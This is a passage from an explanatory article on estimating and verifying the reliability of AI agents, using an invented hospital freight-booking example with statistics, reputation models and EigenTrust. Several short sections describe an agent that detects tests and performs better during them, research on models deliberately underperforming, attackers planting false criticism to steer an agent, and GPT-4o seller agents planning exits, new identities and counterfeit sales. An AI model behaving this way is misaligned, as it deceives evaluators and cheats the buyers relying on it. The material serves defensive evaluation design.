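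If the test items are public, an operator can tune its agent to them, or the answers may have been in the model's training data. Testers therefore keep some items hidden. But an agent must receive a question to answer it, so its operator can record each hidden item the first time a tester uses it. This means testers need a steady supply of new items, for example with different routes, dates and temperatures.

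A third party can test an agent once and issue a signed certificate, so that buyers do not each have to repeat the tests. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example certificate in the verifiable-credential format. The certificate lists the benchmark and its version, an overall score of 0.785, and separate scores for planning, web shopping and other skills. It also contains a digest of the test data, which would let an auditor later confirm which items the tester used without the tester publishing them. The example's digest begins `e3b0c44`, as does the SHA-256 digest of an empty file, so it is evidently a placeholder. A buyer's software would have to check for such placeholders. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes keeping records of these verifications where nobody can alter them. Neither a certificate nor an unalterable record ensures that the tests are relevant to freight, or that the tester is independent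 of an operator that pays for the certificate.

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that the tester used, and changing any of them can make the result out of date. If Coldhaul edits the prompt to favour cheaper trucks, the same model will make different bookings. A changed tool can cause failures even if the model and prompt stay the same. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that MCP servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries, and describes a "rug-pull" attack in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved it.

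Often no single company can see all these changes. Nine of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let customers choose among models from different providers. When customers build their own agents on a platform, the company running it can't anticipate every use, and the customers can't inspect the model. A certificate should therefore identify the model, prompt and tools, and expire on a set date or when any of them changes, whichever comes first. Buyers also need occasional unannounced tests, because an operator may not declare a change.

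### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the new freight agent passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

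| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 53 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An agent that passes thirty tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 9.5%. If its failure rate were higher, it would pass all thirty less than one time in twenty. The 9.5% figure is not an estimate of how often the agent probably fails.

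The limit assumes the tests are independent and resemble the real work. Thirty copies of one easy booking may give little more evidence than a single copy. The limit also assumes the buyer didn't pick the agent because of its clean record. If the hospital tests twenty agents that each fail 9.5% of the time, on average one of them will pass all thirty tests by luck. The hospital should test that agent again with new items before relying on it.

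Demanding a perfect record also excludes good candidates. An agent that fails in only 2% of bookings has about a one-in-three chance of passing 53 tests without a failure. The hospital could make the test fairer by running 84 tests and allowing one failure, which also puts the upper limit just below 5.6%. The agent with the 2% failure rate would then pass about half the time.

### When a check pays

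The purchasing agent can also check each piece of work on delivery. The hospital's break-even point for checking a booking is one case of a general rule. If a check catches a share *d* of failures, and each undetected failure costs *L*, the check saves *dpL* on average. It is worth its cost *C* when

*p* > *C* / (*dL*)

The transport figures again give a threshold of 20/(0.9 × 400), or 5.6%. The table of clean records shows that 53 passes put the upper limit just below this threshold, while 52 would leave it just above. After 53 clean tests, the hospital has reasonable grounds to stop checking every $400 booking. If an undetected failure cost $40,000, the hospital would need about 5,400 clean tests, and it would be far simpler to keep checking.

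This rule assumes that a check never rejects good work. If a check rejects a share *f* of good bookings and each false alarm costs *R*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *fR*)/(*dL* + *fR*). For example, if 5% of good bookings trigger a false alarm that costs $40, the threshold rises from 5.6% to about 6.1%. An unreliable check raises it much further.

### Ways to check delivered work

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
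|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Usually far below a cent per run, plus the work of writing the rules | Anything outside the rules or the available data |
| Repeating the job | The full cost of the job each time | Errors that recur in every run |
| Second model as judge | Cents to dollars per review | Plausible-looking failures |
| Cryptographic proof | Usually far more computation than the job itself | Bad inputs, bad programs and events outside the computer |

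Deterministic checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. For a booking, the code can compare the date, price and temperature range with the order and look up the reference number in the carrier's system. Wibowo and Polyzos describe agents that verify their work with outside tools such as code interpreters. When a model criticises its own output instead, the result depends on the model's ability, and Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can steer the agent by planting false criticism.

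A cheap check can make an expensive one unnecessary. The freight agent fails in 9% of bookings. If a few lines of code catch half of those failures at almost no cost, about 4.7% of the remaining bookings are bad. This is below the 5.6% threshold, so the $20 check would cost more than it saves. It would probably do even worse than these figures imply, because the failures that get past the code are likely to be harder to spot.

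Repeating a job helps when an agent fails only some of the time. Suvarna and colleagues ran each model 32 times on every task. Qwen3.5-9B completed 42.0% of the easier tasks on an average attempt, but 85.0% at least once in 32 attempts. On the harder set, the figures were 21.6% and 56.2%. The model failed one of the harder tasks all 32 times, although its own estimate of success was 88%. Repetition suits route plans and price quotes, but repeating a truck booking may reserve another truck each time.

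The buyer must also recognise which attempt is good, and can use a second model as the judge. When Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the 32 attempts at each of the easier tasks, it chose a correct one 64.6% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, did so 54.2% of the time. GLM-5.2 achieved only about half the possible improvement over choosing at random. On one harder task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its attempts as successful when only one was. A judge that runs on the same model as the worker may also make the same errors.

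A judge's instructions affect how much it costs and how many failures it catches. In the programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a standard review cost $0.23 and a bug-hunting review cost $0.52. The standard review gave 72% of failed work at least a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 45% for the bug-hunting review. A buyer who accepted all work rated 70% or higher would therefore catch 55% of failures instead of 28%, for an extra $0.29 per review.

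These percentages leave out false alarms. With GPT-5.2-Codex, bug hunting lowered the estimates by 11 points for good work and 12 for bad work, so the buyer would also reject more good work. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad work, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Before paying for a judge, a buyer should try it on work of known quality and count how often it accepts bad work and rejects good work.

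Cryptographic proof relies on some calculations being much easier to check than to perform. Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a simple example in 1977. Suppose a service claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The buyer picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For tables with *n* rows and columns, this takes roughly *n*² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes *n*³. A wrong *C* has at most a one in two chance of passing each test, and less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent tests.

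Modern proof systems extend this idea to whole programs. The service supplies a short proof that a particular program produced a given output from a given input, and the buyer can check it quickly. Some systems can also keep the input or the model secret. Generating the proof often takes thousands of times as much computation as running the program, which is hard to justify for a large language model and a $195 booking. Hardware attestation requires much less computation, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Either method could show that Coldhaul used the model it promised, but not that the truck was cold. A $30 temperature logger would be better evidence of that.

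### Candidates that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An operator could build a freight agent that also behaves differently when tested. Test bookings may be recognisable because they come from a certifier's known domain, use invented addresses or never lead to a payment. The agent could handle these with an expensive model and give ordinary customers a cheap one. Even a long and accurate record of passed tests would then mislead customers about the service they would get.

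Barkan and colleagues discuss the reverse problem, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer, and the researchers expect overconfidence to make it miss the target by a noticeable margin. Overconfidence would not help buyers detect an agent that performs better in tests than in real work, because that agent only has to recognise the test and do its best.

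The main defence is to make tests look like ordinary work. The hospital can place small real orders through a normal account, or check a random sample of finished work. If an agent passes announced tests much more often than unannounced ones, either the announced tests are too easy or the agent treats them differently. In both cases, the hospital should base its estimate on the unannounced tests.

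Random checks can also deter cheating where checking every booking would not pay. Suppose a carrier saves $60 by sending an unrefrigerated van, and loses a contract worth $1,500 if the hospital finds out. If a check catches 90% of such cases, cheating loses the carrier money on average once the hospital checks more than about 4.4% of bookings (60/(0.9 × 1,500)). Checking one booking in twenty would be enough, and costs the hospital an average of $1 per booking. This works only if the carrier cannot predict which bookings the hospital will check and has a contract worth keeping. A newcomer that can drop its name and register another has less to lose, so the hospital would have to check it more often.

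## How an agent estimates reliability from its own records

After some months, the purchasing agent's log (again invented) shows 18 good bookings out of 20 with the established freight agent, 3 out of 3 with the new one and 985 out of 1,000 with the booking API. Earlier examples assumed each candidate's success rate, but here the purchasing agent must estimate it from the log. Ranking the candidates by raw success rate would put the new agent first, ahead of the API, because it has a 100% record after only three bookings. The beta model avoids this by starting every candidate with a few imaginary results.

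### The beta model

The model assumes that a partner succeeds with some unknown probability *p*, which is the same on every job. The purchasing agent starts with prior counts *a* and *b*, which work like successes and failures it has already seen. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, its estimate of *p* is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The prior is a beta distribution, which gives each possible value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The chance of the observed record is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with *a* + *s* in place of *a* and *b* + *f* in place of *b*, and the estimate is its average. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used the formula to combine ratings from many users of an online market, but it works equally well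 on one buyer's private log.

Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

| Candidate | Record | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established freight agent | 18 of 20 | 0.864 | 0.696 to 0.970 | 13.6% |
| New freight agent | 3 of 3 | 0.800 | 0.398 to 0.994 | 20.0% |
| Booking API | 985 of 1,000 | 0.984 | 0.975 to 0.991 | 1.6% |

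A $20 check saves more than it costs when the failure rate is above 5.6%, so the purchasing agent should check both freight agents and leave the API unchecked. The width of the interval doesn't affect this decision, because the expected loss on one unchecked booking is $400 times the average failure rate, however uncertain that rate is. The width matters more when the agent decides which partner to try next.

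Under this rule, checks on a partner can stop after 17 clean jobs, which lower its estimated failure rate to 1/19, or 5.3%. The clean-record test described earlier required 53 clean jobs because it set an upper limit on the partner's plausible failure rate. The beta estimate gives the lowest average cost, but only if the prior is about right. A hospital that fears a bad carrier more than it minds paying for unnecessary checks should use the stricter clean-record test.

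### Priors borrowed from similar agents

A uniform prior gives a carrier with no record a 50% chance of success, which is far too low in a business where most trucks arrive. The purchasing agent can instead base the prior on similar agents. If their success rates have an average *m* and a variance *v*, the matching prior has

*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1 and *a* = *m*(*a* + *b*)

With an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, the prior carries as much weight as about 20 jobs, so *a* is 18 and *b* is 2. The new freight agent's estimate rises to 21/23, or 0.913, and the established agent's to 36/40, or 0.900. The new agent now ranks above the established one, though the purchasing agent should still check both. The API's estimate falls only from 0.984 to 0.983, because its record of a thousand jobs outweighs the prior.

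The prior therefore depends heavily on which agents count as similar. If the hospital averages only the carriers it still uses, it leaves out those it dropped for poor work, and the prior is too high. A newcomer may also be a failed carrier under a new name, so the first jobs of earlier newcomers are a better guide than the records of established firms. Success rates measured from short records also vary more than the underlying rates, so the agent has to subtract that extra variation before it calculates *v*.

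*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) uses borrowed priors in a program that sends each request to one of several language models. The program starts with statistics from past requests, given an adjustable weight, so it doesn't have to learn each model's strengths from scratch. A bad starting point can take a long time to correct. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated repeatedly with a group that included a secret saboteur. In one test, the agents rated their partners directly instead of using the beta formula. Those that began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone ranked the saboteur last 14.1 percentage points more often than those that began at 0.9, but the starting point had no clear effect on how many deals they reached.

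### Separate records for different tasks

The established agent's 18 successes may consist of 15 out of 15 local deliveries and 3 out of 5 across a border. Under a uniform prior, that gives estimates of 0.941 for local work and 0.571 for cross-border work, so the overall estimate of 0.864 is too low for the first and too high for the second. Lee and See's functional specificity requires separate estimates like these. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes context-specific records for agents that write and review software, and *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends estimating a language model's reliability separately for each type of input.

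Splitting a record leaves less evidence in each part. Five cross-border jobs are weak evidence on their own, but a borrowed prior can help again. If other carriers complete 80% of their cross-border jobs, and the agent gives that figure the weight of ten jobs, the estimate becomes (8 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 0.733. Splitting eventually becomes useless, because the agent would have only one job in each category and the prior would determine almost the entire estimate.

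### Forgetting and resets

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta model assumes a partner's success probability never changes. This assumption fails when an operator replaces the model behind its agent. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is for the agent to multiply its old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten jobs, however long the record.

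This cap also limits the estimate. Sarker and colleagues used a factor of 0.9 with a uniform prior, and note that this keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12. Even a flawless API would have an estimated failure rate above 8.3%, so the purchasing agent would never stop checking it. If the API really fails in 1.5% of bookings, each of these checks wastes $14.60 on average. With a uniform prior, the factor has to be above about 0.94 for any partner's estimated failure rate to fall below the checking threshold.

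A higher factor, however, makes the agent slower to notice a change. The table shows what happens if the API's operator installs faulty software and half of the next 20 bookings fail, assuming that failures are spread evenly before and after the change.

| Forgetting factor | Most the record can be worth | Estimated failure rate before the change | After 20 more bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 jobs | 9.6% | 45.1% |
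| 0.98 | 50 jobs | 3.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 (no forgetting) | No limit | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If the purchasing agent did not forget old results, it would still not be checking the API after ten failures in 20 bookings. A factor of 0.98 works in both situations, but the best value depends on how many jobs the agent hands out and on how often partners change, which the agent can only guess. Taberner-Miller's program handles a constant stream of requests and can use 0.997, which gives it an effective memory of about 333 requests. A hospital that books three trucks a week would need two years to collect that many results. An agent can instead keep only a fixed number of recent results, as one of the methods in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) does.

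An agent must also decide how to treat the record of a partner it isn't using. If it shrinks only the real counts, the estimate drifts back towards the prior. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks the prior counts as well, so an idle agent keeps its score while the interval around it widens. This seems more sensible for a freight agent that has had no work for a month, since being idle makes its reliability less certain but is no reason to lower the estimate.

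When a partner announces a new version, the purchasing agent can cut the old record's weight, for instance to a quarter. Deleting the record altogether can reward failure. With the borrowed prior, a carrier that has failed in 10 of 20 bookings has an estimate of 0.70. If a new version number deleted its record, the estimate would rise to 0.90, and the carrier's operator would have a reason to release new versions often. The purchasing agent can prevent this by not raising an estimate after a reset until new jobs support the higher figure.

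Unannounced updates don't trigger such a reset, but surprising results can. If the API fails in 1.6% of bookings, the chance of three or more failures in the next ten is about one in 2,200. That many failures would be a good reason to give the record less weight and start checking again.

### Trial work for newcomers

An agent that always picks the highest estimate would send every suitable job to the API and never find out whether the new freight agent is better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, occasionally tries uncertain candidates. For each job, the agent draws one random success rate from each candidate's beta distribution and picks the candidate with the highest draw. After the job, it adds the result to that candidate's counts. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that beta priors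 suit this method because the updated distribution has a simple closed form. If prices differ, the agent can convert each draw into an expected value before choosing.

With uniform priors and equal prices, the new freight agent would win about 6% of the jobs that all three candidates can do, and the established agent about 0.5%. The established agent has a higher estimated reliability than the new one, but after 20 jobs it is very unlikely to be more reliable than the API. The new agent has done only three jobs, so it could still be more reliable than the API. The API can't accept deliveries split between two sites, and the new agent would win about 42% of those.

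Thompson sampling doesn't limit what a trial can cost, so the hospital has to set a limit itself. It can restrict newcomers to $400 bookings and check every one. Each check costs $20 and misses one failure in ten, so a trial would cost $60 on average even if the new agent failed every time. At the estimated failure rate of 20%, a trial costs $28, compared with $6.40 for an unchecked booking through the API. If 6% of jobs go to trials, they add about $1.30 to the average cost of a booking.

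One failure would cut the newcomer's share of those jobs from 6% to about 0.3%. This protects the hospital from a bad carrier but also nearly shuts out a good one that had bad luck. A borrowed prior or a guaranteed number of trials softens the effect. Taberner-Miller's program gives each new model a short period of compulsory trials, then chooses by a fixed score that adds a bonus for uncertainty. She preferred the fixed score to random draws because it interacts more predictably with the program's spending limit. In her tests, the program fitted a new model into its rotation within about 142 requests.

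### Measuring calibration

To check the accuracy of its estimates, the purchasing agent has to record a forecast before each job and compare it with the outcome. The table groups 50 invented bookings by forecast.

| Forecast | Jobs | Successes | Observed success rate | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 4.40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

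A reliability diagram plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated agent's points all fall on the diagonal. Here the first two points are below it, at (0.60, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.70), which suggests over-trust. But the evidence is weak, because a partner with a true success rate of 0.60 would succeed in five or fewer of ten jobs about 37% of the time. Most partners do too few jobs for a separate diagram, so the agent has to combine forecasts about many partners.

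The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², with outcomes again counted as 1 or 0, and uses the same penalty as Hathidara's training reward. A score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The total squared error in the table is 7.95, so the score is 7.95/50, or 0.159.

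An agent that forecast the overall success rate of 0.76 for every job would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.182, because its forecasts would have no resolution. The score can be split to show both effects:

0.159 = 0.006 (miscalibration) − 0.029 (resolution) + 0.182 (uncertainty in the outcomes)

The purchasing agent would gain only 0.006 by correcting its over-trust. To improve much more, it would need better information about individual jobs. The measurement also covers only the partners it hired, so if the agent is too pessimistic about a carrier and never books it, there will be no outcome to reveal the mistake.

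### Failures that never reach the log

All these calculations assume that the log is accurate, but a hospital may not discover every failure. If it notices only 60% of the failures in unchecked bookings and records the rest as successes, a freight agent that fails in 9% of bookings will appear to fail in 5.4%. That is just below the checking threshold, so the purchasing agent would stop checking a partner it should check. None of the extensions corrects this error, because they all use the same inaccurate log.

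The agent should keep checking a random sample of bookings and estimate reliability from that sample alone. If it checks only the bookings that look suspicious, it will underestimate the reliability of honest partners. A check catches 90% of failures, so the agent should also divide the observed failure rate by 0.9.

Late outcomes bias the log in a similar way. A booking can look successful on Thursday even though a pharmacist will find spoiled medicine three weeks later, so the most recent records tend to look too good. Forgetting makes this worse by giving recent jobs the most weight. The agent can leave out each job until most failures of its kind would have appeared, but it will then react later to a real change. It also needs to store enough detail about each job to match a late result to it, as Taberner-Miller's program does for each request. That program also doesn't treat a model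 as neglected while its results are pending.

Disputes are easier to handle, because the purchasing agent can calculate the estimate both ways if the hospital and the carrier disagree about who caused a failure. Changing one of the established agent's two failures to a success raises its estimate from 0.864 to 0.909, which is not enough to end the checks. Jøsang and Ismail also let one job count partly as a success and partly as a failure, so a truck that arrived cold but four hours late could add 0.5 to each count.

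When a language model keeps the log, it may also record good and bad events unevenly. Sarker and colleagues had each agent count its partners' helpful and obstructive acts after every negotiation, while ordinary code applied the beta formula. In their main setting, the agents trusted the saboteur least in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. But their average trust in it stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, because they reported much less negative evidence about it than positive evidence about the others. The estimates ranked the partners well but were a poor guide to how often the saboteur would cooperate.

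### Jobs that fail together

The beta model also treats each job as independent. If the established agent's 20 bookings went out in four truckloads of five, one broken refrigeration unit could ruin five deliveries. A standard correction for grouped data divides the amount of evidence by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With *k* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 20 jobs count as about 6.7 independent ones, and the estimate falls from 0.864 to 0.808.

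The extensions help only slightly. Separate records can isolate a bad route, and forgetting old evidence makes the agent less certain, but neither corrects for the grouping of jobs. To do that, the agent also needs to know which jobs shared a truck, a driver or a model, and its partners may not reveal this.

### Partners that build a record and then cheat

A dishonest carrier can deliver fifty cheap loads on time and then steal an expensive one. After the fifty deliveries, the carrier's estimated failure rate under the beta model is 1/52, or 1.9%. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

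This strategy is called value imbalance. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) includes it in a summary of seller tactics listed by Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen. Another is exit, in which a seller who plans to leave the market cheats because a good reputation is no longer useful. *ReputationPro* (2013) attributes the problem to relying on a single overall trust score, which ignores how the next transaction differs from earlier ones.

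The agent can answer part of this objection by keeping separate records by value. If it keeps one record for bookings under $1,000 and another for larger ones, the fifty cheap loads add nothing to the second. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable jobs more weight. If each cheap load counted as one hundredth of a job, all fifty together would raise the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6. The checking rule also protects the hospital, because for a shipment worth $40,000, a carrier would need about 1,800 clean jobs of full weight before the purchasing agent stopped checking it.

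However, a patient cheat can do honest work in the higher category as well, and no way of counting past jobs reveals a plan to leave. The beta model assumes that a partner fails at random with a fixed probability, but a dishonest partner chooses when to fail. Better statistics can only make the cheat do more honest work before stealing. To prevent the theft, the hospital has to make sure that a partner always has more to lose than to gain by cheating.

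Language-model agents seem able to find such tactics without instruction. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by selling a high-quality item honestly and $6 by selling a low-quality item as high-quality. In answers collected before they acted, all the sellers showed an intention to exploit the end of the market, 63.4% to return under a new identity, and 23.2% to exploit value imbalance. These were stated plans, and the questions may have suggested some of them, but sellers also re-entered the market and listed counterfeits.

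In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. The deposit for a high-quality item was $8, more than the $6 a seller could earn by cheating. Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, even though total sales rose. Each version ran only five times, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

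### Whether there is a true rate to estimate

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Benk and Sokol question the goal of calibrating trust. They argue that calibration presupposes someone who can judge whether an output is correct, a stable standard to judge it by, and a fixed set of goals and options. In their example, a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail takes the path that an AI tool correctly recommends as shorter, then slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker's trust was well calibrated, because the tool was accurate about distance, but perhaps the hiker should have waited or turned back.

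Benk and Sokol accept calibration for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. They object to its use in large-world problems, where people may not know all the options or even what they want. They argue that a more precise mathematical treatment of calibration would not answer this objection, because such treatments assume known goals and a settled problem, and so leave out the difficult cases.

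Their paper is about people who take advice from AI, but the argument also applies to the purchasing agent. The objection has little force when the task is booking a truck that stays at 2 to 8 °C. That is close to a small-world problem, because the hospital can define success beforehand and confirm it with a temperature logger. The objection is much stronger if the hospital hires an agent to recommend a supply strategy. Nobody may ever know what another strategy would have achieved, and a success rate of 18 out of 20 means little if someone had to guess which 18 were successes.

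Even a simple booking can lack the stable standard that the estimate requires. A freight agent might persuade the hospital that 10 °C is acceptable for a short journey. From then on, deliveries that would have counted as failures count as successes, and the freight agent's estimated reliability rises although its work is no better. Forgetting would speed up the rise, because new results replace old ones. The purchasing agent can avoid this by fixing the criteria for success before each job and starting a separate record whenever the hospital changes them. If nobody can state the criteria in advance, the hospital should treat the freight agent's proposal as advice for a person to examine and leave it out of the success rate.

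## How reputations are shared and manipulated

The purchasing agent has made only three bookings with the new freight agent and may never make enough to judge the freight agent from its own log. Other hospitals that have used the freight agent may together have hundreds of results. Yu, Singh and Sycara argue in *Developing Trust in Large-Scale Peer-to-Peer Systems* that reputation systems are needed because strangers with no trusted authority between them have to draw on what others know.

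Shared reports also give agents a reason to behave. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) uses a repeated game in which players are paired at random each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. Cheating therefore gains 1 extra point now but loses 1 point in every later round in which a partner refuses to cooperate. With 100 players, a cheater meets the same victim about once in 99 rounds, so if only the victim remembers, cheating is deterred only when a point next round is worth at least 99% of a point now. If everyone hears about the cheating and refuses to cooperate with the cheater, 50% is enough.

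### Discounting a report

Suppose a nearby clinic reports that the new freight agent completed 18 of its 20 bookings. If the purchasing agent added these to its own log, it would be treating the clinic's word as its own observation. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic gives the report less weight when the hospital has less reason to trust the clinic. It expresses an opinion as belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* good results and *s* bad ones,

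*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The clinic's opinion is then 0.818 belief, 0.091 disbelief and 0.091 uncertainty. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives an estimate of 0.864, the same as the beta model gives with a uniform prior.

The hospital also has an opinion of the clinic as a reporter. If eight of the clinic's last ten reports proved accurate, the hospital's belief in it is 8/12, or 0.667. Discounting multiplies the clinic's belief and disbelief by 0.667, giving 0.545 and 0.061, and counts the remaining 0.394 as uncertainty. The estimate falls to 0.742, and the clinic's 20 bookings now count as much as about three of the hospital's own. If the report came through a second clinic of the same standing, the bookings would count as much as about 1.4 of the hospital's own. If the hospital is sure that a reporter is lying, the report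 adds only uncertainty, because a false report doesn't show that the opposite is true.

In TRAVOS, a 2006 design by Luke Teacy and colleagues, the purchasing agent sets the discount by checking how bookings turned out when the clinic gave similar estimates in the past. From this it calculates the probability *ρ* that the clinic's estimate is accurate, then moves the estimate towards 0.5, the estimate of somebody who knows nothing. With *ρ* = 0.3, the report of 0.864 becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.364, or 0.609. The discount can differ for praise and criticism, which is useful when a clinic praises everybody but complains only with good reason. However, the hospital must have acted on many of the clinic's reports before it can calculate *ρ* with any confidence.

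Discounting doesn't correct for reports that share a source. If two clinics both pass on the same marketplace rating, the purchasing agent will count it twice unless it can identify where each report came from.

### EigenTrust

Most reporters will themselves be strangers, so the hospital needs a way to judge them too. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina compute a trust score for every user at once. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were supplying fake files.

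Each agent subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with every other agent from its satisfactory ones and replaces negative totals with zero. It then divides by the sum, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. This stops an agent from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. The ratings form a matrix *C*, in which each row lists the ratings that one agent gives. The trust values are the solution of

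**t** = (1 − *a*) *C*′ **t** + *a* **p**

Here **t** lists every agent's trust, which adds up to 1 across the network. *C*′ is *C* with its rows and columns swapped (its transpose), so each row lists the ratings that one agent receives. Multiplying *C*′ by **t** adds up those ratings, weighting each by the trust of the agent that gave it. The list **p** divides a total of 1 among agents trusted in advance, such as the network's first members, and *a* is the weight of that advance trust. The calculation starts with **t** = **p** and repeats until **t** barely changes, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

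The method assumes that agents that provide good files also report honestly. This is less plausible in freight, where an excellent carrier gains by giving its rivals bad ratings. The ratings also lose some information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A carrier that always failed and one that nobody has tried both get zero, and two carriers with equal trust scores may be equally good or equally mediocre. The purchasing agent can use **t** to rank candidates but can't compare it with the 5.6% failure rate above which a check is worthwhile.

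### A ring of two fakes

Suppose A and B are honest freight agents that subcontract to each other, and a fraudster runs two fake agents, S1 and S2. B has done nine jobs well for A, and S1 has done one, a cheap delivery. B has used only A. S1 and S2 rate only each other.

| Rating given by | To A | To B | To S1 | To S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
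| S2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network's designers trust A and B equally in advance, so **p** is 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the fakes. With *a* = 0.15, the formula becomes four equations:

*t*(A) = 0.85 *t*(B) + 0.075
*t*(B) = 0.85 × 0.9 *t*(A) + 0.075
*t*(S1) = 0.85 × (0.1 *t*(A) + *t*(S2))
*t*(S2) = 0.85 *t*(S1)

| Round | A | B | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 |
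| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4575 | 0.0425 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4639 | 0.4575 | 0.0425 | 0.0361 |
| Final | 0.3967 | 0.3785 | 0.1215 | 0.1033 |

The fakes end with about 22% of all trust, although the only honest rating they received was A's 10%. In the final state, that rating brings them 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.397, or 3.4% of all trust, in each round. Because they rate only each other, they lose only the 15% of their trust that goes back to A and B through **p**. Their share grows until this loss equals the 3.4% they receive, which happens at about 22%. If S1 had no partner and rated nobody, its trust would go back to A and B each round, and it would end with only 4.2%.

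A closed ring therefore multiplies the trust it receives from outside but can't create any. If A withdrew its rating, the fakes would end with no trust, however highly they rated each other. Adding fakes wouldn't help the ring either, because even a thousand of them would share the same 22% unless they won more ratings from honest agents. This fits a simulation in which Kamvar and colleagues found the method highly effective even when up to 70% of peers formed a malicious group.

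Giving advance trust more weight reduces the multiplication.

| Weight *a* | Fakes' share of trust |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.15 | 22% |
| 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 5% |

A higher *a* also gives less weight to what other agents have learned, and at *a* = 1 the result is just **p**. A good newcomer that the designers have never heard of could not then earn trust. The choice of **p** matters even more, because a fraudster among the agents trusted in advance would receive new trust in every round.

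### False identities and discarded names

A Sybil attack is the creation of many identities to gain influence over a shared system. John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued in 2002 that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. Even if the network gave every identity a puzzle at the same moment and expelled those that didn't answer in time, a fraudster with fifty times the computing power of an ordinary participant could pass as fifty participants, and anyone can rent computing power by the hour. Credentials that tie an agent to a legal operator provide the central authority that such a network lacks.

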